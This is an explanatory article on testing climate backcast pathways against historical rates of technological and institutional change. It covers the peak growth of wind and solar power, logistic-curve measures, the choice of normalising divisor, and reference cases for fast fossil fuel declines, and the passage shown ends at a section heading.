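# Testing backcast pathways against historical rates of institutional and technological change

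## What the test asks and the ideas behind it

A backcast starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead there. One way to test such a plan is to work out how fast each step would have to happen, then look for cases where people have moved that fast before. Researchers have developed this test furthest for climate scenarios. For example, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues found in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021) that in half of the scenarios that keep global warming to 1.5°C, the world's wind output at its peak rate grows by more than 1.3% of total electricity supply per year. In a system that uses 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, that means adding more than 13 terawatt-hours of wind output each year. Researchers can then check whether any country has expanded wind power that fast.

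Cherp and colleagues studied the 60 largest electricity markets and measured the peak growth of wind power wherever growth had stopped accelerating. The typical peak for onshore wind was 0.8% of electricity supply a year, and the middle half of countries fell between 0.6% and 1.1%. *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, by the same researchers for the Breakthrough Institute, puts Ireland's peak at 2.6% but notes that large countries rarely got past 1.5%. Only leading countries such as Germany came near the pace that the whole world would need, so the speed has national precedents, but the whole world has never sustained it at once.

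Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues made a newer comparison, region by region, in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026). They took a path on which governments keep their 2023 pledge to triple renewable capacity by 2030 and then stay in line with 1.5°C. On that path, East Asia and North America would have to add onshore wind 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as in their best years so far, and other regions 2 to 14 times as fast. In the Chalmers University news release *Computational “time machine” shows solar and wind on track for 2°C target*, Jakhmola called such growth rates "demanding but not unprecedented" if the effort begins now. He cited the European Union's target for wind and India's plan for solar power as precedents. Both are plans, and India was adding solar at less than half the planned pace, so they are weaker evidence than growth a country has already achieved.

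### Working back from the goal

Backcasting starts from a chosen end state, such as an electricity system without coal in 2050, and works out what would have to be in place in 2040, in 2030 and next year, whereas forecasting starts from the present and projects where it is heading. The result of backcasting is a pathway, a dated sequence of steps from the present to the chosen end. The speed of a pathway is the change still needed divided by the years left, and nothing in the procedure limits it.

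Such a required rate can be calculated from the figures in Jakhmola and colleagues' article. Onshore wind supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2023, and in the median stricter 1.5°C scenario it supplies 21% in 2030. That increase requires an average of 2 percentage points a year, while the article's own central projection of 13.4% in 2030 implies about 0.9. Delay raises the required rate. To reach the 2040 goal, wind power in Europe and East Asia has to grow by about 2.2 points a year if the acceleration begins only after 2030, compared with about 1.8 if it starts early.

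Climate researchers rarely do this by hand. They use integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the energy system, the economy and the climate, to search for combinations of technologies that meet a given temperature goal. A solution shows that supply meets demand and emissions stay within the limit. It shows whether the technologies could be built in time only to the extent that the modellers have included the relevant obstacles. Jewell and Cherp (2023), in *The feasibility of climate action*, name several that models commonly leave out, including public acceptance, resistance from established industries and the inertia of existing technology.

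They give the example of a well-known 2018 scenario, which Grubler and colleagues built in answer to critics who doubted that the world could remove carbon dioxide from the air on a vast scale. The scenario limited warming to 1.5°C with no carbon removal beyond planting forests, by assuming that the most advanced ways of saving energy would spread rapidly across the world. It is consistent, but the doubt is now whether these energy savings can spread as fast as the scenario requires, rather than whether carbon removal can grow fast enough.

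Jewell later put the complaint more bluntly in a 2026 interview, Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of Apolitical Climate Futures*, saying that climate scenarios "assume technologies will grow as fast as we need them to". This isn't true of every model, since many modellers cap the use of bioenergy, for instance. Models can also assume change that is too slow, and early forecasters badly underestimated how far the cost of solar power would fall. Her point holds wherever modellers have not limited how fast a technology can grow.

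### Possible, plausible, feasible, probable

Writers on climate policy often use these words interchangeably. Jewell and Cherp distinguish them with the example of Anna, who may or may not cross a lake.

It is *plausible* that Anna crosses if she gets a boat and learns to sail. The story is coherent, but nobody has checked whether she can get a boat. It is *feasible* for her to cross if she has a boat and is learning to sail, because there is evidence for the assumptions. She will *probably* cross soon if she has a boat, can sail it and needs something from the other shore. *Possible* is the broadest of the four words and includes crossings that depend on knowledge nobody has yet, such as one in a craft still to be invented.

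Jewell and Cherp define feasible as "do-able under realistic assumptions". Feasible futures are therefore a subset of plausible ones, and probable futures are roughly a subset of feasible ones, though Jewell and Cherp draw both boundaries as blurred. An internally consistent backcast shows that its end state is plausible. Comparing the backcast with past rates of change is meant to test whether that end state is also feasible.

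The difference between feasible and probable is mostly motive. Anna may own a boat and sail well but have no wish to go anywhere. Similarly, governments can be able to conclude a treaty but unlikely to do so because they do not want it. A low probability therefore does not prove that a step is infeasible, and people who treat the two as the same will rule out options that would become more likely if those involved changed their minds.

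### Feasible for whom?

Anna's crossing is feasible for Anna, but most steps in a pathway depend on many people, so an analyst has to say whose ability is in question. The political philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith argued in 2012 that an outcome is feasible if an agent or group of agents can carry out actions that lead to it in a given context. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, Jewell and Cherp took three questions from them: feasibility of what, when and where, and for whom. For the last question, they follow Majone's 1975 rule that a constraint is something outside the policy maker's control.

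The rule classifies the same fact differently for different readers. In their early scenarios, planners at the oil company Shell treated government policy as given and the company's own strategy as open to choice. A minister reading about the same oil market would have to do the reverse.

Jenkins's 2014 study of carbon prices in the United States illustrates the rule. Jenkins estimated that the highest price businesses and households would tolerate was roughly a hundredth of the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does. He concluded that a price at the economically ideal level was politically infeasible and that the country needed other climate policies too. His analysis treats consumers' resistance as a constraint but assumes that policy makers are free to set any price or none. Jewell and Cherp point out that he was writing for policy makers, not consumers. Telling policy makers what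 they themselves were going to decide would have been of little use.

An analyst can err by treating too many decisions as free, which produces a pathway that works only if everyone cooperates, or by treating too many as fixed, which tells readers that something cannot happen when the decision was theirs. Jewell and Cherp think the first error is more common in climate scenarios. They suggest this is because modellers often work closely with the officials who use their results and find it awkward to ask them how much they really control. People can then mistake a technology's presence in the scenarios for evidence that it is feasible.

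A government can also overcome a constraint if it can bear the cost, as Jewell and Cherp show with the German plan to give up coal power. Coal supplied a large share of Germany's electricity, the mining sector was sizeable and the power plants were fairly young, all of which made a coal exit expensive. The government still negotiated one and committed more than €40 billion in compensation to the affected communities. The same costs would have stopped a poorer state, or one more dependent on its coal companies.

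### The inside and the outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, describes two ways to judge whether a plan will keep to its dates. Someone taking the *inside view* studies the plan's stages and the obstacles to each, and imagines how the work will go. Someone taking the *outside view* sets those details aside and asks how long similar undertakings have taken. Kahneman had learned the difference from experience. In 1976 he belonged to a team writing a school curriculum on decision making, whose members expected to need about two more years but needed eight.

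Jewell and Cherp consider most work with climate models to be part of the inside view, along with the long lists of barriers that experts draw up to make scenarios more realistic. The inside view covers only the obstacles somebody has thought of. Adding detail does not fix this weakness and may make it worse, since people tend to find a future more likely when it is described in detail. Past growth rates reflect obstacles whether or not anyone listed them. If growth in wind power in a country peaked at 0.8% a year, that figure already includes the effects of turbine prices, neighbours' objections, the shortage of grid connections and everything else.

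However, the outside view provides little information about causes. France, Japan and Sweden cut their use of coal and oil rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s. The oil crises, state ownership of the electricity companies and the rise of nuclear power could all explain it, and Vinichenko and colleagues, who collected such cases in 2021, did not try to establish which mattered most. The answer matters to planners because a government can order a nuclear programme but not an oil crisis. Past speeds also reflect both what people could do and what they wanted to do. If no country has exceeded a certain rate, that may be because none could or because none tried.

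Critics of the outside view also object that the future will differ from the past because climate policy will be stronger, renewables will be cheaper, and late starters will learn from the pioneers. Jewell and Cherp answer that policy, falling costs and borrowed technology also drove change in the past cases, while vested interests and weak institutions slowed it. This is a good answer to critics who point only to cheap solar panels, but it doesn't rule out a shift in the balance between these forces. A critic with evidence could still argue that one of them will be much stronger this time.

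Kahneman and Lovallo thought the outside view was much more likely than the inside view to produce a realistic estimate when people apply both with equal skill. Their evidence came from the psychology of individual decisions and plans, so extending it to the world's energy system is an assumption. Project planners use the outside view in reference class forecasting, which *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes. They predict a project's outcome from the record of comparable projects, and in 2005 the American Planning Association encouraged using this method alongside traditional ones. The outside view entered climate research largely through a dispute, under way since 2008, over whether scenarios require energy systems to change faster than they ever have.

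### The five steps

Jewell and Cherp combine the two views in what they call a feasibility space, a chart that places the step under test among past cases. Building one takes five steps:

1. Define the target case, with its scale, place and date: for instance, wind power growing worldwide by 1.3% of electricity supply a year before 2050.
2. Find reference cases, meaning past changes similar enough to serve as evidence, such as the growth of wind power in individual countries.
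3. Measure their outcomes in a unit that allows comparison, here the peak yearly addition divided by the country's total electricity supply, so that Ireland and China can stand side by side.
4. Construct the space by charting these outcomes, together with any feature of the setting that affects speed, such as the size of the electricity system.
5. Place the target case in the space and adjust for what is special about it.

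The last step returns to the inside view, and the wind study gives an example of a disciplined adjustment. Most of its reference cases were rich countries that had started early, whereas most of the growth in the scenarios takes place in developing and emerging economies. These might grow faster because they can buy mature turbines and copy what worked elsewhere. Cherp and colleagues checked this against their data and found that countries that started later had not reached higher peak growth rates. In the Breakthrough Institute article, they argue that poorer economic and political conditions cancel out the benefit of learning from others. Later data could overturn the finding, but for now it removes the most obvious reason to expect the world to expand wind power faster than the early adopters did.

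A target case that lies beyond all reference cases may still be possible. Jewell and Cherp label that part of the chart "unprecedented effort" and do not rule out attempting it. They do ask for an explanation of which cause, absent or weaker in the past, would produce the extra speed, and who would set it in motion.

The same steps can be applied to a plan for a treaty or an agency, and researchers have already partly applied them to politics. In 2023, Vinichenko and colleagues charted national pledges to give up coal power. Their reference cases were countries that had made such a pledge, and they plotted each country's share of coal in electricity against how well its government functions. They then drew a line beyond which a country had less than an even chance of pledging.

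There are fewer data on treaties and agencies than on technologies. Wind power data include a figure for every country and year, all in the same unit, while a treaty provides only a handful of dates, and few treaties closely resemble one another. The starting date can also decide the result. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016, according to the Chalmers release. That took less than eleven months, but a pathway that begins before talks open must also allow for the years of negotiation before adoption.

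## Measuring how fast technologies have grown

Between 2008 and 2015, researchers using much the same energy history reached opposite conclusions about whether climate scenarios assume change that is too fast. Much of the disagreement came from the units they used to measure growth. A technology growing by 30% a year may add almost nothing to a country's electricity supply, while one growing by 15% a year may transform the whole system. The stage a technology has reached determines whether its percentage growth rate or the amount it adds relative to the system is the more useful measure.

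### From first projects to saturation

Jakhmola and colleagues distinguish four phases in the growth of a technology such as wind power. In the *formative phase*, costs are high, projects often fail, and output grows slowly and erratically in a few niche uses. In the *accelerating phase*, growth brings experience, larger factories and political support, which lower costs and speed up growth further. Meanwhile, land becomes scarcer, the new supply becomes harder to absorb into the grid, and local opposition grows. The *steady phase* begins once these barriers are as strong as the forces behind the expansion, and a country then adds roughly the same amount each year. In the *slowing phase*, yearly additions shrink as the technology nears the limit of its market.

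The formative phase ends at *take-off*, when growth stops being erratic and becomes sustained. Cherp and colleagues set take-off at 1% of a country's electricity supply. Jakhmola and colleagues checked such thresholds with a statistical method that identifies the year when growth turns from irregular to consistent. The median country took off at a share of 0.8% for onshore wind and 1% for solar, so the old threshold was about right for a typical country. It fits individual countries less well, since the middle half took off anywhere from 0.4% to 1.9% for wind and from 0.4% to 2.8% for solar. Globally, wind took off in 1999 and solar in 2010, each at just over 0.15% of electricity.

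Take-off matters because growth before it is poor evidence of growth after it. A country that doubles its solar output by opening a second solar park has not shown that it can double its output again. A pathway that relies on a technology still in its formative phase must also allow time for take-off, and growth rates from later phases do not include that time.

Technologies also spread from country to country. By 2023, onshore wind had taken off in 63 countries and solar in 90. Jakhmola and colleagues project that the number of countries past take-off will climb from 10% to 90% of its eventual maximum in 23 years for wind and 15 for solar, faster than for earlier energy technologies. They think this speed helps explain why so many people are optimistic about renewables. But it is only the speed at which countries reach take-off, and wind or solar may still grow slowly within a country afterwards,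 whether it started early or late.

Wind and solar power have often grown in bursts, which Jakhmola and colleagues call pulses, because a new subsidy or a change in land-use rules can restart growth after a lull. In standard theory, by contrast, growth slows as soon as it has peaked. Growth after the first pulse was similar or slower in the United States, India, Japan and Mexico, but faster in Greece, Australia and China. Over longer periods the pulses average out to a fairly constant speed, which is why the steady phase can last so long.

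### The S-curve in numbers

Analysts usually describe this course with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve with three parameters:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the technology's share of electricity in year t, and L is the ceiling at which the share levels off. The growth constant k sets the steepness of the curve, and t0 is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling. The share rises at a speed of

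k × f × (1 − f/L)

The factor f makes growth speed up as the technology spreads, and the factor in brackets slows it down as the remaining room shrinks. Their product is largest halfway up, where f = L/2. Putting that value in gives the maximum growth rate:

G = k × L/2 × 1/2 = kL/4

The standard measure of the curve's duration is the time it takes to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, L. The share reaches 10% of L when the exponential term equals 9, which is ln(9)/k years before the midpoint, and reaches 90% the same number of years after it. The climb therefore takes 2 × ln(9)/k = ln(81)/k, or about 4.39/k years.

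Take an invented technology with a ceiling of 30% of electricity and a k of 0.3 a year. Its maximum growth rate is 0.3 × 30/4 = 2.25 percentage points a year. It needs 14.6 years to climb from 3% to 27% of supply, which are 10% and 90% of its ceiling. Its speed at four points on the way looks like this:

| Share of electricity | Growth relative to its own size | Addition to its share |
|---|---|---|
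| 1% | 29% a year | 0.29 points a year |
| 3% | 27% a year | 0.81 points a year |
| 15% | 15% a year | 2.25 points a year |
| 27% | 3% a year | 0.81 points a year |

The technology takes about 11 years to grow from 1% to 15%. Over that time, its percentage growth rate halves, but its yearly additions rise almost eightfold.

Judging a plan by relative or absolute growth can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose a plan has solar power rising from 10% to 20% of the world's electricity in five years, or about 15% a year. That is modest by the standard of Kramer and Haigh's 2009 article, which found that new energy technologies grew by about 26% a year for their first two decades. In absolute terms, however, the plan needs 2 percentage points a year, more than any country achieved with solar in the study by Cherp and colleagues, where the fastest, Chile, peaked at 1.8.

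For a very small technology, by contrast, percentage growth overstates the effort involved. Going from 0.1% to 0.4% of supply in two years means doubling every year, far above 26% growth. Yet this adds only 0.15 percentage points a year, and solar has grown faster than that at its peak in at least three-quarters of the countries where Cherp and colleagues could measure the peak. Percentage growth is a fair way to compare technologies at the same early stage, but absolute additions are a better guide to effort once a technology supplies a substantial share.

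Another advantage of the maximum growth rate, G, is that it can be estimated more reliably than the ceiling. A ceiling of 45% with a k of 0.2 also gives a G of 2.25 points a year, as does a ceiling of 20% with a k of 0.45. Such curves rise at the same speed around their midpoints, so data from a country whose growth has already peaked can determine G while the ceiling remains uncertain. Jakhmola and colleagues report that estimates of G are robust to the choice of S-shaped formula. Estimates of the ceiling often change a great deal as new data come in, which is one reason curves fitted to early data mispredict.

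### Dividing by the size of the system

Cherp and colleagues divided additions by electricity supply. This is one form of *normalisation*, which makes systems of different sizes comparable across countries and decades. The choice of divisor also affects the result.

For a power technology, the obvious denominator is *electricity supply*, which gives an easily read share. But this share doesn't show growth in the electricity system itself. If supply doubles by 2050, adding 1% of supply a year takes twice as much new output at the end as at the start. Dividing by supply also makes growth look faster in small countries, where a few large wind farms can raise the national share by a whole percentage point. The highest rates Cherp and colleagues found all come from fairly small countries.

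Dividing by *total energy*, usually primary energy (the energy in fuels and natural sources before conversion), lets analysts compare power stations with oil refineries or cars. However, this divisor penalises efficiency. If two scenarios build the same number of wind turbines but one uses less energy overall, that one will seem to expand wind power faster because its total is smaller.

Dividing by *GDP* compares the addition with what an economy can pay for, but obscures how much has to be built. Suppose the world builds 100 gigawatts of a technology a year now and 300 gigawatts a year in 2060, while its economy triples and its energy use grows by half. The pace triples in gigawatts, doubles relative to energy use, and stays the same relative to GDP.

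van Sluisveld, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing future patterns of energy system change in 2 °C scenarios*, found this effect in real scenarios. When they divided by GDP or by investment, future rates were less likely to exceed past ones than when they divided by primary energy. They recommend choosing the divisor to suit the question. Primary energy or total capacity suits a question about building power plants, and a money measure suits a question about whether the world can afford them. A global average can still mislead on the second question, because developing economies were investing about 3.5% of their GDP in energy supply and industrialised ones only 1.3%.

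### Why similar histories led to opposite verdicts

In an influential early criticism, *Dangerous assumptions* (Pielke, Wigley and Green, 2008) examined the whole economy rather than single technologies. It looked at energy intensity (energy use per unit of GDP) and carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy) in 35 reference scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Reference scenarios describe a future without climate policy, and policy makers look mainly at the additional cuts needed beyond them.

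Pielke, Wigley and Green measured the cuts from a different baseline, a world whose technology stays as it was in 1990. Against that baseline, holding carbon dioxide at about 500 parts per million means avoiding 2,011 billion tonnes of carbon emissions by 2100 in the median case. The IPCC assumed in its reference scenarios that 77% of this would happen without any climate policy, and the share ranged from 57% to 96% across individual scenarios. In all the scenarios, energy intensity fell between 2000 and 2010. In reality, both energy intensity and carbon intensity rose from 2000 to 2005, partly because China and India were developing so fast.

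Their calculation shows how much progress the scenarios assumed. It is weaker evidence that such progress cannot happen, because five years during an Asian boom are a short record from which to judge a century. Over the longer period from 1970 to 2010, the world's carbon emissions per unit of GDP fell by around 1% a year, according to figures that van Sluisveld and colleagues cite.

*No quick switch to low-carbon energy*, by Kramer and Haigh, proposed two "laws" for how single energy technologies grow, based on past growth worldwide. Under the first, a new technology grows by about 26% a year for two decades, a hundredfold increase, until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy. Under the second, its growth then becomes linear, and the technology eventually settles at a constant market share. If the second law holds, a scenario cannot assume that a technology will keep its early percentage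 growth rate once it has become large. The energy scholar Smil was similarly doubtful, and in 2008 warned policy makers against relying on "computerized fairy tales".

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with a different measure. They collected growth data on eight technologies, including oil refineries, coal power, passenger jets, cars and compact fluorescent light bulbs, and fitted a logistic curve to the total capacity ever installed of each. They then compared the curve's ceiling, divided by the world's primary energy use at the curve's midpoint, with the time capacity took to grow from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

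The further a technology spread, the longer it took, and the eight technologies fell close to a single line on which final extent doubled with about every 4.6 additional years. Wilson and colleagues then fitted the same curves to six low-carbon power technologies in eight scenarios from MESSAGE, a widely used energy model. Nearly all of them grew more slowly than technologies of similar extent had in the past. Nuclear power had taken 19 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling worldwide, but it took more than 85 in every scenario. To match the historical pattern, nuclear growth in the scenarios would have to take half as long or reach a thousand times the extent.

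By the formula above, a duration of 19 years means nuclear power initially grew by about 26% a year, the same as Kramer and Haigh's figure. The two papers' estimates of past growth are consistent, but their conclusions differ because Kramer and Haigh studied what happens once rapid early growth ends, whereas Wilson and colleagues compared whole life cycles, some of which last a century in the scenarios.

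Wilson and colleagues treat their result with caution. They have just eight data points, and the gap narrows when they compare the scenarios only with past power stations. Their method also leaves out technologies still growing exponentially, so the historical sample includes wind power only from Denmark and no solar power. Other researchers worry most about the growth of these technologies. MESSAGE also limits how much each technology may grow in a given period, so the slow growth may simply reflect limits that the modellers set too low. The researchers repeated the test on REMIND, a model that handles growth limits more flexibly, and got broadly the same result, except that solar power now matched the historical pattern.

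*A critical review of global decarbonization scenarios* (Loftus, Cohen and colleagues, 2015) compared energy intensity, carbon intensity and the rate of low-carbon power plant construction in 17 scenarios with the historical record. According to Grist, the review drew on studies in which carbon dioxide emissions fall by 50 to 90% by mid-century. Van Sluisveld and colleagues report that construction relative to GDP was broadly in line with history, and became unprecedented only where a scenario restricted some low-carbon technologies and the rest had to grow faster to compensate.

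That result is reassuring but narrow, because GDP is the most lenient of the common divisors and building plants is only part of the task. Jenkins and Cohen, two of the same researchers, wrote in *The Role of Energy Intensity in Global Decarbonization Efforts* (2015) that cutting emissions while the economy grows requires "an unprecedented acceleration" in the decarbonisation of the world's energy.

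Van Sluisveld and colleagues applied several measures of growth to the same scenarios to see how much the result depends on the measure. They used five models and a scenario in which all countries immediately begin cooperating to keep warming below 2°C. Measured in gigawatts a year, the growth of wind and solar power stays within past records until 2030, but between 2030 and 2050 it exceeds coal's record, the highest of any power technology. When growth is divided by GDP, wind and solar still exceed their own records in those decades but not coal's. Similarly, investment rises to about $2.5 trillion a year, well above any past level, but stays within its historical range as a share of GDP.

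Of the measures tested, emissions compare least favourably with historical rates. After 2030 they have to fall by about 5% a year worldwide. They fell by 2 to 3% a year in Sweden between 1974 and 2000, after the first oil crisis, and by 2 to 4% a year in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union after the Soviet collapse. Dividing emissions by GDP does not close the gap here. Emissions per unit of GDP have to fall by 6 to 10% a year by 2050, compared with 3 to 5% a year in the fastest Asian regions of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

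In *Diffusion of low-carbon technologies and the feasibility of long-term climate targets*, Iyer, Hultman and colleagues (2015) limited how fast technologies could grow in a climate model and tested whether it could still meet climate targets. Iyer (2015), in *Low-Carbon Technologies and Climate Change Mitigation Policy in an Imperfect World*, reports a medium limit of 10% a year, a high limit of 15%, and targets of 450 and 550 parts per million of greenhouse gases, measured as carbon dioxide equivalent. Limits on renewables and on carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide and keeping it underground) generally raised costs more than limits on nuclear power or bioenergy. When the researchers limited these technologies together, the model had no solution in some cases.

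They also found that long delays in climate policy greatly amplify the effect of such limits. At 10% a year, a technology needs 28 years to grow from 1% to 15% of supply, and at 15% a year it needs 19. A delay uses up years that the technology needs to grow from a small base, when a percentage limit allows only tiny additions. At a share of 30%, growth of 10% would add 3 points in a year, more than wind has ever added in Ireland. A fixed percentage limit can therefore be too strict while a technology is small and too loose once it is large.

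Most of these findings are compatible once the units are clear. Relative to a growing economy, individual technologies in the scenarios mostly expand no faster than successful technologies did in the past. But emissions have to fall faster than they ever have, because new plants cut emissions only if old ones close, and this has to happen in most countries at once. In line with this, *Exploring the Feasibility of Low-Carbon Scenarios Using Historical Energy Transitions Analysis*, a later paper that applies several such tests to low-carbon scenarios, finds the speed of their coal phase-out somewhat at odds with past trends. Analysts should choose the unit before seeing the results, because choosing it afterwards could let them conclude either that a scenario fits the historical record or that it doesn't.

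### Wind and solar in sixty countries

Cherp and colleagues avoided some of these problems by measuring many countries in the same unit and at the same stage of growth. The 60 electricity markets they studied produce about 95% of the world's electricity. By 2018–2019, wind power had taken off in 37 of them and solar in 31. Takeoff came first in the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, then in large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Russia and the Gulf states, which have large fossil fuel subsidies, were still below the takeoff threshold.

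The researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the yearly data for each country past take-off. If growth had already passed its steepest point, they calculated G as a percentage of the country's total electricity supply. They left out countries where growth was still accelerating, because those countries had not yet reached their maximum. They were surprised to find that most of the countries had already passed their peak growth. ENGAGE's interactive tool, *Growth model-wind and solar power*, shows the curve for each country.

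The table compares the results with worldwide growth in scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C, all in percent of total electricity supply a year.

| | Onshore wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| Typical national maximum | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Middle half of countries | 0.6–1.1 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Fastest country | 2.6 (Ireland) | 1.8 (Chile) |
| Rarely exceeded by large countries | 1.5 (e.g. United Kingdom) | 1.1 (e.g. Japan) |
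| Half of the 1.5°C scenarios exceed | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| A quarter of the 1.5°C scenarios exceed | not given | 3.3 |

The gap is wider for solar than for wind. Global wind growth of 1.3% a year would still be slower than the United Kingdom's at its peak, but solar growth of 1.4% a year is faster than Japan's. A quarter of the scenarios have solar growing by more than 3.3% a year, a rate three times Japan's and nearly twice Chile's.

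Even a growth rate that a large country has reached is harder for the world to match. If growth peaks in different years in different countries, some are speeding up while others are slowing down, so the world's peak is lower than the average of the national peaks. For example, if two countries of equal size each peak at 1% a year, but ten years apart, their combined rate never reaches 1%. For the world to add 1.4% a year, countries would have to peak at nearly the same time or individually grow well beyond that rate.

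Measured by electricity generated, solar power's typical peak growth rate was lower than wind's. This also counts against a popular argument for optimism. Many researchers expected solar power to expand faster than technologies built in large units because solar panels are small and mass-produced. According to the Breakthrough Institute article, solar power also seems to grow more slowly in countries that adopted it later, even after allowing for sunshine, income per head and fossil fuel exports.

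These maxima may still be exceeded. Cherp and colleagues left out countries where growth was still accelerating, and these may turn out to be the fastest. Pulses of growth can also lift a country above an apparent peak, as happened in Greece, Australia and China. However, Jakhmola and colleagues found that the distribution of G across countries stays stable over time for several technologies, so higher peaks in some countries need not change the typical value. Worldwide, onshore wind growth has passed a detectable peak, while solar growth is still accelerating.

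Cherp goes further than this evidence allows. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, he suggests that "there may be natural limits" to how fast the two technologies can grow, and he calls for research into how feasible other climate solutions are. That research is sensible, since a plan that needs solar power to grow at twice Chile's rate should have an alternative. But the peaks in his data occurred under particular subsidies, prices and grid rules, and the same release proposes changing some of these. It recommends that China, India and other large Asian economies make fossil fuels more expensive relative to renewables and support connecting renewables to the grid, so that renewables grow faster than electricity demand and eventually displace fossil fuels.

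## Choosing historical cases and placing a pathway among them

Researchers can check a plan for wind power against how fast wind power has grown elsewhere, but no region of Asia's size has ever closed much of its coal power within ten years. To test a plan for Asia to do so, the analyst has to decide which past changes are similar enough to count as evidence, and this choice can determine the result before any calculation begins.

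Estimating how quickly India could give up coal power requires choosing which countries to compare it with. India is a large, fairly poor democracy that produces coal and has many young power stations. Each of these traits places it in a different group of countries with a different record, and nothing about India shows which group is the right one. Philosophers of probability call this the *reference class problem*. Describing India more exactly doesn't solve it, because each added detail removes cases from the group until only India is left, and India has no record of giving up coal.

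### A few close cases or many distant ones

Jewell and Cherp start by requiring that a reference case belong to the same broad kind of social process as the target case, with similar forces driving and blocking it. To study solar power replacing coal, the analyst looks at earlier cases of one technology displacing another. For a change in diet or travel habits, past changes in smoking and seat belt use are a better guide.

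Within the right kind of process, they advise looking for similar outcomes in similar contexts. Technologies might count as having similar outcomes if they do the same job, come in units of similar size and complexity, or have reached the same stage of growth. Context includes the system's size, wealth, institutions and other relevant features, such as dependence on imported energy.

Researchers interpret "similar" differently. Loftus and colleagues compared electric cars with diesel engines, and underground storage of carbon dioxide with oil and gas drilling. In 2020, van Ewijk and McDowall compared carbon capture with flue-gas desulphurisation, which removes sulphur from power-station exhaust. In 2022, Odenweller and colleagues assessed the European Union's hydrogen plans using comparisons as distant as nuclear weapons and high-speed railways.

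Historical cases that closely resemble the pathway are easier to defend, but there are few of them, and a sample of three is too small to show whether the fastest case was typical or exceptional. A sample of fifty would be large enough, but critics may fairly question whether some of its cases, such as a bomb programme, are relevant to hydrogen plants. Odenweller and colleagues partly addressed this objection by separating technologies that governments deployed in an emergency from those that spread conventionally.

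Jewell and Cherp still see value in one or two well-chosen cases. They examined the Step Change Scenario, an Australian plan to replace coal with solar and wind power. Until 2029, coal declines about as fast as it did in Britain between 1988 and 1998. From 2029 to 2040, the pace is similar to that of Britain's second decline, from 2007 to 2017, and of France's move away from oil between 1974 and 1984. But Britain's decline stalled between those two periods, and electricity demand was shrinking during the second. France replaced its oil mainly with nuclear power. The Australian plan includes neither shrinking demand nor nuclear power, so planners can use the comparison to see where they would have to do better than Britain and France did.

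A country's own trends and official plans can also serve as reference cases. Plans often reflect local obstacles that are absent from foreign cases. However, the test becomes circular if officials based their plans on the same scenarios being tested.

Jewell and Cherp concede that, beyond similarity of cause, there is "no fail-safe algorithm" for identifying reference cases. The analyst must decide how large a country has to be to be included, how far back to look and whether to keep a case with an unusual cause. They ask that any feature used to sort the cases have a causal link to the outcome. Several features may meet this condition but produce different samples, so a careful analyst also reports how the result changes with the sample.

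### How fast countries have given up fossil fuels

Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021) had to make all these choices in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*. They asked whether fossil fuels had ever disappeared from electricity systems as fast as they do in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. No primary energy source has declined worldwide since the industrial revolution began, so they studied individual countries and regions.

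They began with the 105 countries that use more than 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year, about as much as Uruguay or Costa Rica. In smaller countries, closing a single generating unit can look like a national transition. They smoothed the data for 1960 to 2018 with three-year averages and picked out the ten-year periods in which coal, oil or gas power fell fastest. They measured each decline relative to the whole electricity system:

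D = (S1 − S0) / ((T0 + T1)/2)

Here S0 and S1 are the electricity generated from the fuel at the start and end of the decade, and T0 and T1 are the total electricity supply in the same years. Suppose a country's coal power falls from 60 to 30 TWh while its total supply grows from 180 to 220 TWh. Coal power has halved, but the decline is 30/200, or 15% of average supply. A fuel that provides a tenth of the electricity cannot decline by much more than 10% on this measure.

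The researchers then narrowed the sample to 43 cases, of which 37 are national, five regional and one global. They dropped declines of less than 5% of supply in a decade, which they considered too slow to reflect a real technological shift or policy effort. They also dropped 97 declines in which the fuel returned to its earlier level within ten years. Finally, they excluded systems under 100 TWh, about the size of Norway's or the Netherlands', because the smallest region in the scenarios is more than 15 times larger.

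Excluding small systems affects the result most. Fossil fuels declined by more than 30% of supply in 11 cases, but ten of these were in countries using less than 50 TWh, such as Denmark between 2007 and 2017. Among countries using 100 to 1,000 TWh, every decline was slower than 25% except the 30% fall in British coal between 2007 and 2017. Declines in countries above 1,000 TWh rarely exceeded 10%, though coal in the United States fell by 19% between 2008 and 2018. Including the small countries would add ten precedents for a 30% decline, all in systems hundreds of times smaller than Asia's.

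Vinichenko and colleagues attribute the pattern to the diversity of large systems. A large system contains many regions, political interests and kinds of power station, so a new technology or regulation is unlikely to affect them all at once. The pattern could also arise by chance, because the world has more small countries than large ones and therefore more chances of an extreme result among them. The researchers split the sample at 100, 200 and 300 TWh, tested whether chance could produce the difference, and concluded that the number of small systems probably did not fully explain it.

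Growth in electricity demand also matters, because new power stations have to cover it as well as replace the old fuel. Between 2008 and 2018, coal in the OECD fell by 11% of supply while demand grew by 1%, so other sources had to add 12% of supply. In the scenarios with the least overshoot of 1.5°C, Asian coal falls by a median of 31% of supply in ten years, and median demand growth in Asia is 27%. In a scenario with both medians, other sources would have to add 58% of supply in a decade, or nearly 6 points a year. A region that matched Ireland's peak rate for onshore wind and Chile's for solar at the same time would add only 4.4 points a year.

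### Dividing the chart into zones

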